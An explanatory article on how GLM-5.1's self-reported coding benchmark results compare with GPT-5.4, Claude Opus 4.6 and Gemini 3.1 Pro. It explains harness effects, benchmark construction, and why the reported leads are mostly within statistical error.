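# GLM-5.1's coding benchmark results against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro

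## GLM-5.1 and the three models it was compared with

GLM-5.1 is a large language model for programming work that the Chinese company Z.ai released in April 2026. According to DeepLearning.AI's article *GLM 5.1 Aims for Long-Running Tasks*, it scored 58.4% in Z.ai's own run of SWE-Bench Pro, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (57.7%), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (57.3%) and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (54.2%). The test draws on code changes from real software projects. In a post of 7 April, reproduced by longform.social, Z.ai also ranked the model third in the world on three coding tests combined, and first among models that anyone can download. GLM-5.1 trailed Gemini on most tests of reasoning and knowledge.

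### The terms of a coding test

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, together with a procedure that uses them to continue a text. Training sets these numbers. On its own, a model can only produce text. For example, if a user complains that a calendar program shows every meeting an hour late after the clocks change, the model can guess at the cause but cannot open the program to check.

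To do that, the model needs a harness (some developers say scaffold), the program that lets it read files, run commands and submit work. The model writes a request to search the code for anything about time zones, and the harness runs the search and adds the result to the text the model reads. The model then requests a file, writes a correction, requests a test run, gets an error message and tries again, perhaps for dozens of rounds, until it submits its changed code. The model and harness together are called an agent.

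A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. For the calendar bug, the rule would be a set of automated tests that the repaired code must pass. Some check that meetings now appear at the right hour, and these failed before the repair. Others check that the reminders still work as they did before. An agent that corrects the hour but breaks the reminders gets no credit for the task. The 58.4% is the resolve rate, which is the percentage of tasks in which the code passes every graded test.

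The choice of harness can change a model's score substantially. Google DeepMind's data sheet *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) lists two results for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex on the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0. The model scored 64.7% with Terminus-2, a simple harness that can run any model, and 77.3% with Codex, OpenAI's own harness. That 12.6-point difference is three times the gap between the first and last of the four models on SWE-Bench Pro, though other settings may also have differed.

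The 77.3% is self-reported, meaning the developer measured and published it. A self-reported score may be accurate, but the developer chose the harness, instructions and limits, and others may not have repeated the run. Z.ai's 58.4% is also self-reported. At least two of the scores beside it seem to be as well, since OpenAI had already announced 57.7% for GPT-5.4 and Google DeepMind had announced 54.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

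A model is open-weight when its developer publishes the weights, which lets anyone with enough hardware run it without the developer's servers or permission. A closed-weight model stays on the company's machines. Outsiders can use and test it through an app or an API (a connection for other programs), but only while the company offers it. Z.ai calls its model "open-source", which slightly overstates its openness because the company has not disclosed the training data or methods.

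### What GLM-5.1 is

Z.ai is the international brand of Zhipu (TechNode, *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark*, 2026). The company is based in Beijing and grew out of a research group at Tsinghua University (Beijing Municipal Government, *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough*, 2026).

GLM-5.1 is an update of GLM-5, which Z.ai released in February 2026. The research firm SemiAnalysis compared the configuration files in the two downloads and found them identical except for the version number of a software library. The two models therefore have the same design but different weights, the numbers set by training. Z.ai's release notes, *New Released*, mention only the later stages of training, in which a finished base model learns from examples of good work and from trial and error, so GLM-5.1 is most likely GLM-5 with further training.

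GLM-5.1 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 256 small sub-networks, called experts, and a routing step sends each token (a word or piece of a word) through 8 of them. One additional expert handles every token. Z.ai's repository page, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, lists 744 billion parameters in total, of which 40 billion are active for any one token. Each token therefore takes roughly as much computation as it would in a model with 40 billion parameters, but the machine has to keep all 744 billion in memory.

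Some reports, including VentureBeat's, put the total at 754 billion parameters. This higher figure comes from counting every number in the download, which SemiAnalysis puts at 753,864,139,008. Based on the layer sizes in the configuration file, the 78 main layers and the vocabulary tables have about 744 billion parameters. One extra layer, which drafts tokens ahead of time to speed up the output, has roughly 10 billion more, and Z.ai's figure presumably leaves it out.

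GLM-5.1 takes in only text, up to about 200,000 tokens at once. For a coding agent, this limit applies to the whole working session, including the reported problem, the files it has opened, the error messages and its own notes. Long sessions require a lot of computation because an ordinary network of this type compares each token with every token before it. GLM-5 and GLM-5.1 use a less demanding method from another Chinese developer, DeepSeek, in which a small indexing component first selects 2,048 earlier tokens and the network attends only to those. Zhipu's GLM-5 Team estimated in its technical report, *GLM-5* (2026), that this reduces the computation for these comparisons by a factor of 1.5 to 2 on long texts.

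Z.ai published GLM-5.1's weights under the MIT licence, which allows anyone to use, alter and sell the model. Few people can run it at home, because the download is 1.51 terabytes according to the programmer Simon Willison (Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.1*). Willison tried the model through an online service.

### A release in two steps

Paying users had GLM-5.1 before the weights came out. On 20 March, Zixuan Li, Zhipu's global head, wrote on Twitter, "Don't panic. GLM-5.1 will be open source." The model appeared on 27 March with two lines in the release notes and no blog post, according to Sharma's *GLM 5.1* (2026). Build Fast with AI's *GLM-5.1 Review* (2026), published on 28 March, gives the same date and adds that every subscriber to Z.ai's Coding Plan had access. Z.ai's current release notes list the model only once, under 7 April, the day Z.ai released the weights.

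The first score to circulate came from Z.ai's internal coding test, where GLM-5.1 had 45.3 points and Claude Opus 4.6 had 47.9, according to Build Fast with AI. When the weights were released eleven days later, GLM-5.1 had a narrow lead over Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro, and Z.ai claimed that the model could work alone on one task for up to eight hours.

### How Z.ai trained GLM-5 to write code

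Z.ai has not published a technical report specific to GLM-5.1. It said it had optimised the model for coding agents but did not explain how. The closest substitute is the GLM-5 report, which is fairly detailed.

The team first trained GLM-5 to predict text, using a corpus with a large share of code. In a middle stage, they trained it on software projects presented in a form close to an agent's work. They combined a project's files, a written complaint or request (an "issue") and the change a programmer had submitted in response (a "pull request") into one long sequence. They collected about 10 million pairs of issues and pull requests, which came to about 160 billion tokens after filtering. In the same stage, they extended the length of text the model could handle from 32,000 tokens to 128,000 and then to 200,000.

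The team then used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate good examples. Many of the examples were records of agents working on software that was running. The team left mistakes in the records so that the model could learn how to recover from them, but did not train it to reproduce the mistakes themselves.

The last large step for coding was reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and training makes successful behaviour more likely. The team built over 10,000 practice environments from real issues in thousands of projects, in nine programming languages. An automated pipeline worked out how to install each project and run its tests. As in the calendar example, it then sorted the tests into those that fail but should pass after a correct repair, and those that already pass and should continue to. Language models wrote thousands more tasks for the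 command line, some based on real examples and others on web pages about code, and automated checks removed those that did not run.

The learning rule compares attempts at the same task with one another. If attempt *i* at task *x* earns the reward *r*(*x*, *yᵢ*), and the average over all attempts is *r̄*(*x*), then the attempt counts in training with the weight

*r*(*x*, *yᵢ*) − *r̄*(*x*).

If the model tries the calendar bug eight times and succeeds twice, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average reward is 0.25. Each success gets a weight of +0.75, which makes its steps more likely in future, and each failure gets a weight of −0.25, which makes its steps less likely. A bug that the model always or never fixes has no effect, which is one reason to want thousands of tasks of varied difficulty.

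Attempts at coding tasks vary greatly in length, and chips that wait for the slowest one sit idle. The team therefore used one group of chips to produce attempts continuously and another to update the model, with the first group receiving the new weights at intervals. In this asynchronous arrangement, an attempt may come from an older version of the model than the one being trained. The *GLM-5* report describes several fixes: the team dropped attempts that had started with too old a version, ignored individual tokens whose probability had shifted too far since the model generated them, and discarded attempts that failed because the practice environment had crashed.

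The practice tasks have much the same form as those in SWE-Bench Pro, with a real project, a written issue, and tests that check the solution. GLM-5 had practised this format at length, so the benefit is more likely to show on that benchmark than on, say, chemistry questions. This is not evidence that the benchmark's own tasks were in the training data, and other developers may well train in a similar way. It is a reasonable guess that GLM-5.1's extra training was more of the same.

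### The three rivals

GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are all closed-weight models that had been on the market for between one and two months when GLM-5.1's weights came out.

The American company Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the oldest of these models, on 5 February 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.6*, which also lists its weights as closed. In its announcement, Anthropic put coding first, saying the model planned more carefully than its predecessor, kept going longer on agentic tasks and handled large codebases better.

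Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *Google introduces Gemini 3.1 Pro model for advanced reasoning tasks*). It is also a mixture-of-experts model. In its announcement, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, Google presented the model mainly as an advance in reasoning and initially offered it as a preview. It is available through Google's apps, cloud services and API.

GPT-5.4 followed on 5 March, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4, its most powerful model for enterprise work* (2026). OpenAI described it as a general model for professional work with the coding skills of GPT-5.3-Codex, the more specialised model from the harness example. OSS Report's *GPT 5.4* confirms that its weights are not public.

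GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each accept up to a million tokens, about five times GLM-5.1's limit, though Anthropic offered that length only as a beta and OpenAI's coding tool only as an experiment. VentureBeat listed GLM-5.1 at $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens, compared with $2.50 and $15 for GPT-5.4 and $5 and $25 for Claude Opus 4.6.

Developers let users choose how much a model reasons before it acts, so the same model can be tested at different effort settings. Claude Opus 4.6 has four, from "low" to "max", and OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 at settings from "none" to "xhigh". More effort usually costs more and takes longer, but it can raise the score. A benchmark result for GPT-5.4 therefore reflects one of these settings and one harness.

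By December 2026, all four makers had replaced these models with newer ones. Zhipu had released GLM-5.4, according to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026). In November, Dubach (2026) noted that Claude Opus 4.6 remained available only as a legacy model.

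## Z.ai's SWE-Bench Pro result and the size of the lead

GLM-5.1's score of 58.4% works out to about 427 of the 731 public tasks, and GPT-5.4's 57.7% to about 422, so the lead that Z.ai announced over its nearest rival was roughly five tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 was about eight tasks behind GLM-5.1, and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 31. Chance could easily produce a five-task lead, and the four scores did not come from one common test.

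### How Scale AI built the tasks

The American data company Scale AI built SWE-Bench Pro because leading models had begun to do very well on an older benchmark, SWE-Bench Verified. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *SWE-Bench Pro* that 161 of the 500 tasks in the older set required changing only one or two lines. They left such small edits out of the new benchmark. Its reference solutions change an average of 107.4 lines across 4.1 files.

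The 1,865 tasks come from 41 software projects and fall into three sets. The public set, which anyone can download, has 731 tasks from 11 open-source projects. The private set has 276 tasks from 18 codebases that Scale AI bought from startups. The company publishes scores on these tasks but keeps the code private. The third set has 858 tasks from 12 other open-source projects, which Scale AI holds back to check later whether developers have tuned their models to the public tasks.

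Z.ai's result covers only the public set, where models tend to score higher. Deng and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7% of the public tasks and 17.8% of the private ones, while GPT-5 fell from 25.9% to 15.7%. The private tasks use startups' code, which may be harder to work on. The models may also have seen some of the public code in training, and these scores aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

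Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* page divides the benchmark's construction into four steps, the first of which is sourcing, or choosing the projects. For the public and held-out sets, Scale AI took only projects with "copyleft" licences such as the GPL, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code on the same terms. It reasoned that AI companies would be wary of training on such code. The licences are only a legal deterrent, since the code is still on the open internet.

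Next, engineers built an environment for each project, which is a packaged copy of the software with everything it needs to run. This gives every agent the same starting setup.

In the third step, harvesting, Scale AI searched the projects' histories for pairs of consecutive commits (saved versions of the code) in which the newer one fixed a bug or added a feature and also added new tests. The older version became the starting point of the task, the new tests became part of the grading, and the rest of the change became the reference solution. Scale AI kept a pair only if some tests failed on the old version and passed on the new one, and others passed on both. It also ran the tests several times on the reference solution and dropped tasks whose results varied. Human reviewers then removed tests that were irrelevant to the task or too broad.

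In the last step, human writers rewrote the task descriptions, because programmers often describe their changes very poorly. One commit in the paper has only the message "enable vCard v4.0 contact import (close #1328)". A writer turned this into a full bug report, with steps to reproduce the fault and the behaviour a user should expect. The writers also added a list of requirements to each task and, where necessary, an "interface", which gives the exact names of the functions and classes that the tests use.

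When Deng and colleagues removed these additions and gave GPT-5 only the problem statement, its resolve rate fell from 25.9% to 8.4%, and that of Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 22.7% to 8.2%. They attribute the drop to tests that accept a narrow range of solutions, so a model that has to guess the names can write working code and still fail. A score on SWE-Bench Pro therefore mostly reflects how well an agent carries out a detailed specification in a large codebase, and much less whether it can work out what a vague complaint calls for.

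### One task from request to grade

The paper includes the full text of one task, which concerns Open Library, an Internet Archive project that aims to have a web page for every published book. Its BookWorm component fetches information about books from Amazon and a database called ISBNdb. When neither has a good record, Open Library ends up with a poor one. The task is to make BookWorm try Google Books as a fallback.

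The agent gets the code as it was before the real programmers made this change, along with the problem statement, eight requirements and the interface. One requirement is that if Google Books returns several results for a single ISBN (the number that identifies a book), the program must log a warning and skip the book. Among other things, the interface specifies a function called `fetch_google_book` and the file it belongs in. The function takes a 13-digit ISBN and returns Google's raw response, or nothing if the request fails.

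An agent would probably first search for the code that handles Amazon lookups. It would then write the new functions, connect them to the existing lookup and run the project's existing tests. Its copy of the code does not include the new tests. Finally, it would submit its changes as a patch, a file that lists the lines to add and remove.

The tests then run in the prepared environment with the patch applied. The fail-to-pass tests check the new behaviour. According to the problem statement, they cover a complete Google Books record, records with missing fields, and searches that return no match or several. They all fail on the original code, which lacks the new functions. The pass-to-pass tests are older and might reveal whether the agent broke the Amazon lookup while rearranging the code.

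As with the calendar bug, there is no partial credit, so an agent that handles everything correctly except the case of several matches gets the same zero as one that submits nothing. GLM-5.1 failed about 304 of the public tasks, and the resolve rate doesn't show how close it came to solving them. Some of those failures may be due to flaws in the tasks, since OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* later found many of the public tasks to be faulty.

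### Z.ai's table and test settings

Z.ai published its results in the model card, the description that accompanies a download. A copy of the card on the model-sharing site Hugging Face lists SWE-Bench Pro scores for eight models as percentages. The task counts below are those percentages converted to whole tasks.

| Model | Developer | Score | Tasks solved, of 731 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | Z.ai | 58.4% | 427 |
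| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 57.7% | 422 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 57.3% | 419 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | Alibaba | 56.6% | 414 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | MiniMax | 56.2% | 411 |
| GLM-5 | Z.ai | 55.1% | 403 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 54.2% | 396 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | 53.8% | 393 |

The model card also has a column for DeepSeek-V3.2, but no score for it on this benchmark.

All eight models scored within 4.6 points of each other. GLM-5.1 scored 3.3 points higher than GLM-5, its predecessor with the same design, a larger gap than its lead over either GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6. That comparison is also probably the fairest in the table, because Z.ai had good reason to test its own two models the same way.

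According to Lushbinary's *GLM-5.1 Benchmarks Breakdown* (2026), Z.ai used OpenHands, an open-source harness, with an instruction prompt tailored to the benchmark. The model could work with up to 200,000 tokens of context and write up to 32,768 tokens at a time. Z.ai set the temperature to 1, so the model picked each token at random according to its own probabilities. It set top_p to 0.95, which ruled out the least likely tokens. Two attempts at the same task can therefore diverge early and end differently. Lushbinary mentions an average of five runs for Terminal-Bench 2.0 but gives no number of runs for SWE-Bench Pro.

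The tailored prompt might only explain how to submit a patch, or it might contain advice that raises the score by several points, such as a reminder to reread the requirements before finishing.

Run settings can affect scores on this benchmark. Deng and colleagues first ran models with a limit of 50 turns and $2 per task, and GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the public tasks while Claude Sonnet 4 solved 17.6%. On the Scale Labs leaderboard, where the usual limit is 250 turns with no cap on cost, GPT-5 has 41.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 has 42.7%. GPT-5 went from 8.3 points ahead to 0.9 points behind. The models were the same in both cases, though other details of the runs may have changed too. A 0.7-point lead between two models run under different setups is much more fragile than GPT-5's 8.3-point lead was.

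### Where the rivals' scores came from

OpenAI measured GPT-5.4's 57.7% score at the "xhigh" effort setting, in a research environment that it said could give slightly different output from ChatGPT. OpenAI didn't name a harness for this score in its announcement.

Google DeepMind says its 54.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro came from a single attempt on the public set. Its table also lists 55.6% and 56.8% for two older OpenAI models, the same scores OpenAI reports. Developers commonly copy each other's published numbers, and Z.ai seems to have done so for GPT-5.4 and Gemini.

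Developers know how to get the best out of their own models and have a strong incentive to do it, so a table of self-reported scores compares each model near its best. If Z.ai had run GPT-5.4 in OpenHands with a prompt written for GLM-5.1, OpenAI could reasonably have objected. But the table also mixes differences between models with differences in harness, prompt, effort and cost. To avoid this, one group has to run every model under the same setup. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), takes this approach.

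The score for Claude Opus 4.6 is harder to trace. Anthropic's own figure is 53.4%, not 57.3%. It appears in *SWE-bench*, a reference page that compares the model with Claude Mythos Preview, and in longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, a summary of Anthropic's document on that model. Z.ai probably could not have used this figure, because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview is dated 7 April, the day Z.ai released GLM-5.1's weights. Google left Claude Opus 4.6's SWE-Bench Pro score blank in its February comparison, which suggests that there was no official score at the time.

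The source of Claude Opus 4.6's 57.3% is not known, and the model card doesn't explain it. Z.ai may have run the model itself, and if it used OpenHands with the same prompt and limits, 58.4% against 57.3% is the closest to a like-for-like comparison between GLM-5.1 and a leading closed model in this row. Z.ai may also have taken the number from someone else's test, in which case it is no more comparable than the other models' scores.

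Using Anthropic's score for Claude Opus 4.6 would have increased GLM-5.1's lead over it from the eight tasks Z.ai claimed to about 37, or 5.0 points. More importantly, the two scores for Claude Opus 4.6 are 3.9 points apart, which is more than five times the gap between GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.4.

The Lushbinary article gives a third number for Claude Opus 4.6, 54.2%, but this is a mistake. The article seems to have taken Claude's scores from the Gemini column of Z.ai's table.

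### How much of the lead could be chance

Even with identical setups, a score on 731 tasks is only an estimate of how well a model does on work of this kind. A different selection of tasks, or another run of the same ones, would give a somewhat different result. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error. For a resolve rate *p* on *n* tasks, it is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

With *p* = 0.584 and *n* = 731, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points, or about 13 tasks. The 95% confidence interval is roughly two standard errors either side of the score, from 54.8% to 62.0%. The scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 are well inside this range, and Gemini's is just below it. Scale AI calculates its margins the same way. *SWE-Bench Pro*, an older results page from the company, describes them as 95% intervals from binomial statistics, and the current leaderboard lists them as about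 ±3.6 points for scores near 50%.

A comparison between two models has to allow for error in both scores. If the two runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors:

√(1.8² + 1.8²) ≈ 2.6 points.

This gives the following intervals for GLM-5.1's lead. A negative number means that the other model is ahead.

| Compared with | Lead in points | Lead in tasks | 95% confidence interval, in points |
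|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.7 | 5 | −4.4 to 5.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Z.ai's figure | 1.1 | 8 | −4.0 to 6.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's figure | 5.0 | 37 | −0.1 to 10.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.2 | 31 | −0.9 to 9.3 |

All four intervals include zero, but some of the gaps are stronger evidence than others. If GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.4 were equally good, a gap of at least 0.7 points in either direction would still occur almost four times in five. If GLM-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were equally good, a gap as large as the one between their scores would occur only about one time in ten. The scores are therefore almost no evidence that GLM-5.1 is better than GPT-5.4 at these tasks, and moderate evidence that it is better than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

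This calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because it treats the two scores as if they came from separate sets of tasks, when every model faced the same 731. Deng and colleagues found that in some projects every model they tried solved fewer than 10% of the tasks, while in others some models solved more than half. If a set contains many hard tasks, all the scores fall together, and the difference between two models changes much less.

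A paired comparison makes use of this by looking at the results task by task. Tasks that both models solved, or that both failed, say nothing about which is better. What matters is the number that only GLM-5.1 solved, *b*, and the number that only the other model solved, *c*. The lead is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and its standard error is

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*.

If GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.4 solved 370 of the same tasks, GLM-5.1 would have solved 57 that GPT-5.4 did not, and GPT-5.4 would have solved 52 that GLM-5.1 did not. The standard error would then be 1.4 points, compared with the 2.6 calculated for independent runs. It would be smaller still if the models had solved more tasks in common.

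A five-task lead can't reach the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, however much the two models' results overlap. In the most favourable case, the models would have had the same result on 726 tasks, and GLM-5.1 would have won the other five. If the models were equally good, each of those five would be like a fair coin toss, and five tosses all land the same way one time in 16, or 6.25%. The eight-task lead over Claude Opus 4.6 would pass the threshold only if the models differed on no more than about a dozen tasks, and two separately trained models are very unlikely to agree that closely.

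A paired comparison could change the conclusion about the lead over Gemini. The 31-task lead would be statistically significant at the 5% level if there were fewer than about 250 tasks that one model solved and the other didn't. If the two models' results were independent, there would be about 360 such tasks. The true number is probably lower, since the same tasks tend to be hard for both models, and it could easily be under 250.

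Determining whether the lead reflects a better model would require knowing which tasks each model passed and failed, but Z.ai's table has only totals. Both models would also have to face the same version of the tests, and several attempts per task would help separate a difference in ability from luck. Unless both models used the same harness, prompt and limits, there would still be no way to tell how much of the difference came from the model. Adding more tasks would not fix that, because a better harness would help on those too.

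### How long the lead lasted

GLM-5.1 came first in a table that Z.ai put together from its own result and other companies' scores. Some accounts of the release wrongly say that it took first place on Scale AI's own leaderboard. In October 2026 the Scale Labs leaderboard still had no entry for GLM-5.1, and the only Z.ai model on it was the much older GLM-4.6, with 9.7%.

Claude Mythos Preview scored 77.8% on the same 731 tasks, according to *SWE-bench*, and its system card came out on 7 April, the day Z.ai published that table. The model solved about 142 more tasks than GLM-5.1, a difference far too large to be chance. Anthropic averaged the score over five trials at maximum effort. It gave the model only to a selected group of technology and cybersecurity companies, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) explains, so Z.ai's claim to the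 best result was true only of generally available models.

Among those models, GLM-5.1's lead lasted nine days. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April with a score of 64.3%, 5.9 points ahead of GLM-5.1. That gap is outside the margin of error even when the two runs are treated as independent. By Anthropic's measurements, Opus 4.7 scored 10.9 points higher than Claude Opus 4.6.

GLM-5.1 stayed ahead of other open-weight models for a few days longer, until Moonshot AI reported 58.6% for Kimi K2.6 on 20 April. The 0.2-point difference amounts to one or two tasks, so it is even less meaningful than GLM-5.1's lead over GPT-5.4 was.

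Z.ai beat its own result in June with GLM-5.2, which scored 62.1% according to *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*. The comparison table for that release, reproduced in AlphaNeural's *GLM-5.2*, puts Claude Opus 4.8 first with 69.2%, followed by GLM-5.2, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max with 60.6%, MiniMax M3 with 59% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with 58.6%. GLM-5.1 was sixth of eight, 0.2 points behind GPT-5.5. The best score on the public set later reached 80.3%, according to OpenAI, up from 23.3% eight months earlier.

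## The average over SWE-Bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and NL2Repo

Z.ai based its claim that GLM-5.1 was third in the world, and first among open models, on an average of three coding benchmarks. GPT-5.4 averaged 58.0, Claude Opus 4.6 57.5, GLM-5.1 54.9 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 52.0. First place among open models is well supported, but third place overall is less certain, mostly because GPT-5.4's score on one of the benchmarks came from a different harness.

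### How Terminal-Bench 2.0 works

SWE-Bench Pro covers only changes to existing software. Terminal-Bench 2.0 covers a wider range of command-line work, such as compiling a program, training a model or configuring a system. It has 89 tasks in 16 categories, and Lacoste's *Terminal-Bench 2* describes each task as a request for a concrete result, such as a compiled program or a fixed bug.

The first version of Terminal-Bench came out in May 2025. By November, Merrill and Shaw were replacing it with a harder version, partly because some of the old tasks were unreliable (*Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor*, 2025). One task relied on downloading from YouTube, which kept changing its bot defences, so the same solution could work one day and fail the next.

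*On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (Pi, Lam and colleagues, 2026) explains that each task has a written instruction, a container (an isolated computer system with the files the task needs), a set of tests, and a reference solution that proves the task is possible. The agent doesn't see the tests or the reference solution.

In a task called query-optimize, the agent has to improve a database query. With the Terminus-2 harness, the model works through a terminal and has no special tools for opening or editing files. At each step it receives the text on the screen and replies with an analysis, a plan, the commands to type and whether it has finished. The harness types the commands and sends back the new screen. The model would probably start by looking at the tables and timing the original query, then try a faster version and check that the results still match.

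The tests run when the model declares it has finished. The agent gets one attempt and has to pass every test, according to Inspect Evals' *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, the documentation for a version of the benchmark in a UK government software collection. The score is the percentage of tasks passed, usually averaged over three or five runs of the whole set.

Terminal-Bench 2.0 has only 89 tasks, so each one is worth 1.1 percentage points. Inspect Evals ran OpenAI's small model GPT-5 mini on them once and estimated a standard error of 5.0 points. Averaging more runs reduces the effect of luck in individual attempts, but it doesn't make the 89 tasks more representative of command-line work in general. Scores can also change over time. GPT-5 nano scored 7.9% with the Terminus-2 harness on the official leaderboard in October 2025, and 13.5% when Inspect Evals repeated the test with the same harness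 that December. OpenAI may have updated the model in between without changing its name.

Z.ai's model card on Hugging Face has two rows for Terminal-Bench 2.0, one for scores with the Terminus-2 agent and one for the best score each developer had reported.

| Model | With Terminus-2 | Best self-reported score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | none listed | 75.1% (Codex) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.5% | none listed |
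| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.4% | none listed |
| GLM-5.1 | 63.5% | 69.0% (Claude Code) |

GLM-5.1 came last of the three models with a Terminus-2 score, although the gaps are small. It trailed Claude Opus 4.6 by 1.9 points (fewer than two tasks) and Gemini by 5.0 points (between four and five tasks). GLM-5.1 scored 5.5 points higher in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, than in Terminus-2, while the older GLM-5 scored 56.2% in both.

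### How NL2Repo works

NL2Repo tests whether an agent can write a whole software library from a description. In *NL2Repo-Bench*, Ding, Long and colleagues (2025) built the tasks from 104 real Python libraries, choosing ones of 300 to 120,000 lines that passed all of their own tests. Annotators then wrote a specification for each library, detailed enough that someone could rebuild it without seeing the code. The specifications average about 18,800 tokens.

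The tests call functions by name, so a task would be impossible if its specification left out a name. The annotators therefore used a program to list every function and class in the original library, and described each one. Python experts checked the descriptions against the code. The team also had leading agents try the tasks, and a senior engineer reviewed the failures for any caused by an unclear specification.

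One of the libraries, Math-Verify, checks whether two mathematical answers are equivalent. Its specification lists the packages to install and the files to create, and gives the exact form of the two main functions. The first, `parse`, finds the mathematics in text. For example, it must turn "the price is $1,000.99" into the number 1000.99. The second, `verify`, compares two expressions. In its lenient mode, it must treat sin(*x*) + *x* and sin(*y*) + *y* as equivalent.

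The agent starts with this document and an empty folder, and has no limit on the number of rounds it can work. The original library's tests then run on the code it produces. NL2Repo gives partial credit, unlike the other two benchmarks. If the agent's version of Math-Verify passed 60% of the tests, it would score 60% on that task. The final score is the average over all 104 tasks.

GLM-5.1 could therefore have scored 42.7% while completing far fewer than 44 libraries. When Ding and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code, it scored 40.2% but passed the full test suite for only three libraries. Even when they let it see the tests in advance, it scored 59.4% and completed only 18.

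Persistence matters a lot on this benchmark. GPT-5 scored only 21.7% in the paper, and in 84.5% of tasks it never declared the work finished. It tended to stop and ask whether to continue, with no user there to answer.

In Z.ai's table, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest NL2Repo score of the four models, at 49.8%. GLM-5.1 followed with 42.7%, then GPT-5.4 with 41.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 33.4%. GLM-5.1 scored 6.8 points higher than GLM-5, twice its gain on SWE-Bench Pro.

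GLM-5.1, with a limit of about 200,000 tokens, beat two models that accept a million, although Ding and colleagues thought the larger limit was an important advantage. The shorter limit may be enough, since their figures for the specification, the code (10,000 to 50,000 tokens) and the conversation (about 90,000) add up to less than 160,000.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's score of 33.4% in Z.ai's table looks low. Its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored slightly higher in the paper, at 34.2%. For that test, the researchers had switched Gemini from their usual harness, OpenHands, to Cursor's because the model kept getting stuck in loops. If Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same trouble in the run behind Z.ai's figure, 33.4% understates what it can do.

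### How GLM-5.1 came third

The three-benchmark average gives each test equal weight. For GLM-5.1, it is

(58.4 + 63.5 + 42.7) / 3 = 54.9.

The same sum for the other models gives the following results.

| Model | SWE-Bench Pro | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | NL2Repo | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 57.7 | 75.1 (Codex) | 41.3 | 58.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.3 | 65.4 | 49.8 | 57.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | 58.4 | 63.5 | 42.7 | 54.9 |
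| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.2 | 68.5 | 33.4 | 52.0 |

Z.ai's launch chart had the same averages for the top three, so this must be how it ranked GLM-5.1 third. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, it used the Terminus-2 scores for GLM-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6, and GPT-5.4's only score, which came from Codex. Using GLM-5.1's higher score of 69.0% from Claude Code would have raised its average to 56.7.

The average combines percentages of tasks completed, on SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, with a percentage of tests passed on NL2Repo, where the work is mostly incomplete. Because the three benchmarks are weighted equally, one Terminal-Bench task moves the average as much as eight SWE-Bench Pro tasks. GLM-5.1's five-task lead over GPT-5.4 on SWE-Bench Pro adds 0.2 points to its average, less than one more completed Terminal-Bench task would add.

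The small benchmarks also make the average imprecise. GLM-5.1's Terminal-Bench score has a standard error of 5.1 points, calculated by the same method that earlier gave 1.8 points for SWE-Bench Pro. The standard error of its NL2Repo score depends on how much results vary between libraries, but it can't be much more than 4.9 points. The average therefore has a standard error of between 1.8 and 2.4 points. The difference between two models' averages has a standard error of roughly 2.5 to 3.4 points if their results are independent.

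GLM-5.1 was 3.2 points behind GPT-5.4, 2.6 behind Claude Opus 4.6 and 2.8 ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each gap is about one standard error, so a different selection of similar tasks could easily have changed the order. As with SWE-Bench Pro, the real uncertainty is probably somewhat smaller because the models were tested on the same tasks.

### What would change the order

GPT-5.4's lead over GLM-5.1 in the average comes entirely from Terminal-Bench 2.0, where it scored 11.6 points higher. GLM-5.1 was slightly ahead on SWE-Bench Pro, by 0.7 points, and on NL2Repo, by 1.4. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.4 also had the advantage of running in Codex, while GLM-5.1 ran in Terminus-2, a basic agent harness.

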